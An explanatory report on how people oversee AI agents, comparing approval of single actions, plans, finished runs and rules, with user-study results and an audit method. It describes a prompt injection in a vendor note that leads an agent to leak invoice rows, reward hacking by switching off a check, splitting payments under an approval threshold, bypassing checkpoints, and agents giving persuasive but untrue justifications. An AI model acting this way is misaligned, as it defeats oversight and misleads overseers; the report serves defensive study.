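| What the overseer approves | Actions it can protect | Cost to the overseer | What can get through |
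|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | Those whose later value the overseer foresees | A decision at every step | Harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps |
| An action with the agent's reason | Exploration, sacrifices and hedges whose purpose the overseer would otherwise miss | Checking the reason as well as the action | Bad actions with good arguments |
| A plan | Exploration, sacrifices and hedges that the plan connects to their purpose | One longer review, with fewer facts available | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
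| A finished run | Exploration and sacrifices that paid off within the run | A long record to read, after any damage | Hidden defects, and bad decisions with lucky results |
| A batch of runs | All four kinds | Many runs and some statistics | Rare disasters |
| A written rule | All four kinds, if the rule provides for them | Careful drafting and regular updates | Cases nobody foresaw |

A plan can also protect randomization if it states the probabilities, but raters need a batch of runs to check whether the agent kept to them, and even a large batch can miss rare failures.

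### Single actions and their history

Judging actions one at a time can also make an overseer too lenient. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. An attacker has hidden instructions in a vendor's note, and they lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. When the agent later asks to send that report, the tool, the file name and the recipient all look fine.

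Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| What the overseer saw | Approved harmful requests | Approved legitimate requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
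| The same facts, with a summary of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. People found the work much more demanding with both fuller displays than with the short description. When the harm depended on a link across several steps, the summary didn't help, and people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the fuller displays.

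A record of earlier steps can show harm that has built up, but not what a diagnostic test is for, because the agent hasn't used the result yet.

### Approving plans

A plan shows the diagnostic test alongside the repair that depends on it, but people can still overlook a flaw in a plan or spoil a good one. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise an agent built on GPT-3.5 in six simulated everyday tasks. Depending on their group, participants could edit the agent's plan, correct its individual actions, do both or do neither. The table shows how often the agent achieved the right result.

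| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step. Some participants who could edit the plan fixed this. In the alarm task, participants' edits made a correct plan worse. The trip plan was also correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only people who reviewed its actions could correct that. The averages for the four groups did not differ significantly.

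Participants found it hard to recognise bad plans. For the three tasks with flawed plans, their trust matched the plan's quality in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and group. He et al. suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look trustworthy. Even with a top-rated plan, 235 of 717 runs ended in a wrong result, nearly always because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Current agents are far more capable than GPT-3.5, so these failure rates are out of date, but approving a plan still doesn't check the details that the agent fills in later.

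Planning may help partly because the agent asks questions first. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, had 24 people use a Microsoft spreadsheet agent with and without a plan mode. In plan mode, the agent asked clarifying questions and then proposed a plan of up to seven steps. Participants answered 88 of its 99 questions, but only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan. With plan mode, they stated 14% of their requirements after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, compared with 41% without it. The finished spreadsheets were similar, and participants took longer with plan mode (10.4 minutes against 8.8), though they preferred it on most measures. Plan mode therefore gave the agent a natural time to ask clarifying questions, which rating single replies tends not to do.

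Approving a plan also doesn't prepare people to step in later. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise an agent on live websites, using four strategies. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at correcting those actions once they were visible. Plans also change during a run, and participants in early research for *Plover* (2026), an interface for supervising agents, struggled to keep track of the changes. An agent should therefore ask for approval again if it drops a diagnostic test or a backup from the plan, because the overseer may have approved the other steps only on condition that the agent did that one.

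### Finished runs and checkpoints

An overseer can see from a finished run whether the agent used the diagnostic test, but reading the run may take a long time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge answers that a web agent had already produced. With the standard record of the agent's steps, they judged 73% of the answers correctly. With a new display that linked each requirement to the evidence for it, they judged 77% correctly, a difference of only two answers out of 48. They recognised wrong answers faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

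More checking doesn't necessarily help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An overseer who approves finished runs can therefore reward a defective repair as readily as a sound one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a summary of a run can also leave out the moment the agent took the decisive action.

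Checkpoints during a run are a compromise. Suppose a job has 30 steps of one minute each, every step has a 3% chance of going wrong, and each check takes two minutes. If a check finds a mistake, the agent repeats everything since the last check. With k steps between checks, the expected time in minutes is

(30/k) × (k + 2)/0.97ᵏ.

Checking every six steps takes about 48 minutes, compared with about 93 for checking every step and about 80 for checking only at the end. A longer stretch between checks can also include both the diagnostic test and the repair that uses it, so the overseer can judge them together.

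In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a more detailed model to place checkpoints and tested it with 48 people. Participants finished 13.5% faster with checkpoints than when they reviewed the work only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the checkpoints. The model minimises time on the assumption that overseers can correct the mistakes they find. If a mistake at some step could do permanent damage, the overseer needs a check before that step, even if the model would place it elsewhere.

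### Approving rules

Approving a written rule comes closest to approving a policy. For example, an overseer could let the agent run any diagnostic test that changes nothing, up to an agreed budget, and require a backup before every deletion. The agent then doesn't have to justify each test or backup separately. A rule can also set the probability with which a guard checks each door, or require the agent to keep a promise even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

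*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to apply rules to permissions. The system blocks actions on a forbidden list, then approves those on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. If the categories are too coarse, the system blocks safe actions, and if they are too fine, somebody has to keep a long list up to date.

People often write rules that allow far more than they need. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. Its figures are 5% for rules that allow any command, and another 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. A user who is tired of approving Python scripts one by one may allow them all without realising that a script can also delete files. Anthropic's automatic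 check therefore ignores these broad rules.

Instructions can also remove oversight that a designer thinks is in place. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints that the surrounding software enforces from those that exist only in an instruction. A later instruction can cancel the second kind, and it can get the agent to bypass the first, for example by adding an option that forces a command through. An overseer who approves a rule should therefore find out what enforces it.

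### From approving actions to watching and interrupting

Experienced users rely less on approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent may stop using it early.

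Judging a stretch of work as a whole will probably penalize actions with delayed benefits less than scoring each action separately. The people who supervised robots in Teegavarapu and colleagues' experiment also tolerated single poor moves and intervened when progress stalled. But a long diagnostic test can look like stalled progress. In Anthropic's data, 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, while in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. The data don't show how many of the slow steps would have been useful.

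In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested another way to reduce the number of approvals. A capable AI system would ask a person before any consequential decision, such as a large payment or firing someone, and would otherwise act freely. The person would have to understand the reasons, drawbacks and benefits before approving, so the system might first have to teach them the background and even quiz them.

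This would protect low-stakes exploration and small sacrifices, because nobody would review them individually. It would also leave people more time for the decisions that remain. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API appear irreversible. However, a model made this estimate from single actions, and Hossain and colleagues' invoice example shows how a harmful result can depend on earlier steps. Similarly, an agent could stay under a threshold on single payments by splitting one payment of 10,000 into a hundred payments of 100, so the threshold should apply to the total.

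Schulman called the idea deeply flawed. He said businesses would be under pressure to drop the approvals because they slow work down. His more serious objection was that regulators would be pressed to require human approval merely to protect jobs, and much of the benefit of AI would be lost.

### Auditing an existing scheme

A designer can test a scoring scheme for bias by comparing the scores with what the steps lead to. The numbers in the following audit are invented.

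The designer picks 200 scored steps at random from recorded runs. For each one, they restore the situation before the step, then have the agent finish the job 100 times after taking that step and 100 times after taking a step drawn afresh from its policy. The difference in success rates estimates the scored step's advantage. The designer counts a step as helpful if it adds at least 20 successes and harmful if it removes at least 20. Smaller samples would be misleading because, if about half the runs succeed, 20 continuations of each kind would show a gap of at least 20 percentage points by chance for roughly a quarter of the steps that make no difference.

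| Overseer's score | Raised success | Little difference | Lowered success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 54 | 74 | 12 | 140 |
| Low | 18 | 22 | 20 | 60 |

The 18 low-scored steps that raised success may be good actions that the overseer undervalued, or they may be reward hacks that the overseer was right to reject. To find out, the designer checks the results with a separate test that the agent has never seen and can't influence. Suppose 12 of them also improve results on this test. Training on outcomes would have rewarded the other six too, although they raised only the original measure of success, for example by switching off a check that the agent's work would have failed.

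The designer should run the same test on the 54 high-scored steps, because a hack can fool the overseer too. If 50 of them pass, 62 steps were actually helpful, and the overseer gave low scores to 12 of those (19%).

This could still be ordinary carelessness. The designer therefore asks someone who hasn't seen the scores to sort the 62 helpful steps by kind.

| Kind of helpful step | Number | Scored low |
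|---|---|---|
| Exploration, short-term sacrifice or hedge | 22 | 9 (41%) |
| Other | 40 | 3 (8%) |

A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so it is good evidence of a bias against actions with delayed or uncertain benefits. Automatic sorting needs checking by hand. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes an agent that receives 29 from a calculator instead of the correct 30 and continues with 30 without comment. One detector correctly records that the agent did not reuse the error, while another records that it did not visibly check the result. A designer who used only one of these labels could misjudge the agent's behavior.

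Next, the designer shows the overseers how the agent meant to use each of the 12 undervalued steps. If the overseers then raise nine of the scores, the main problem was missing information, and reviewing plans would probably help. They may have a good reason to keep the other three low, such as a breach of privacy that neither test measures.

The continuations also depend on the agent's skill. An agent that ignores test results will make every diagnostic test look useless, so the designer should repeat some of the comparisons with a more capable agent completing the task.

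Hedges and randomization need different checks. If a backup matters in one run out of a thousand, it will usually help in none of 100 continuations. The designer can instead cause the failure in a simulator and weight the result by the failure's real probability. For randomization, the designer has to count choices over many runs. A guard who checks the first door with probability 0.75 will do so on between 67 and 83 nights out of 100 about 95% of the time, so a count of 90 suggests that the policy has drifted. The designer can also use these records to check whether the agent's stated confidence is calibrated.

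An easier check uses only the overseers' ratings. They first choose between pairs of single steps, and later between complete runs that contain those steps, without being told which steps belong to which runs. A reversal occurs when an overseer prefers one step but prefers the run that contains the other, as with the clumsy overseer who chose shipping over refactoring. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the designer also has them judge some pairs of steps twice. If 30 of 100 choices reverse between steps and runs, but only 12 of 100 reverse when overseers repeat the same judgement, about 18 reversals per hundred need another explanation. Luck in a particular run could account for some of them, so it helps to show several runs for each step.

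The designer can train copies of the agent with longer horizons in an isolated environment. Comparing their training scores with their results on a separate test helps show whether the copies are hacking the reward or finding value that step-by-step approval missed.

| Training score with a longer horizon | Separate test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The step scores missed later benefits |
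| Rises | Stays the same or falls | The agent is exploiting the reward |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The step scores already cover later benefits, or training found no better strategy |

### When agents learn to argue for their actions

Asking the agent to justify a step is the easiest way to give an overseer missing information. If the agent explains which repair it will make after each possible test result, the overseer can see why the test is worth an hour. But training on the overseer's scores rewards any explanation that raises them, whether or not it is true. An agent that runs the test but then guesses which repair to make can give the same explanation and get the same score.

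An account of sensible work easily reassures people. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The new display made this worse, raising average confidence in wrongly accepted answers to 4.8 out of 7, from 3.6 with the standard record. It showed a green tick for every requirement the agent counted as met, including those it had not met. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes an agent's written record of its work as "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence". Schulman's quiz has the same weakness, because a person can understand an agent's reasons without knowing whether they are true.

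The audit can measure both effects. Suppose the overseers score the 200 steps again after reading the agent's reasons. They now give high scores to 8 of the 12 good steps they had undervalued, but also to 7 of the 20 harmful steps they had rejected. If each good step raises the chance of success by 30 points and each harmful one lowers it by 40, the changed scores gain 8 × 30 = 240 points and lose 7 × 40 = 280, so the overseers would have done slightly better without the reasons.

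The balance can also worsen as the agent learns in training which arguments work, so the designer should repeat the comparison with each new version. Overseers can limit the damage by asking for checkable claims and comparing them with a record the agent doesn't write. Hossain and colleagues built their summaries from such a record, and their monitor never reads the agent's own account of its actions.
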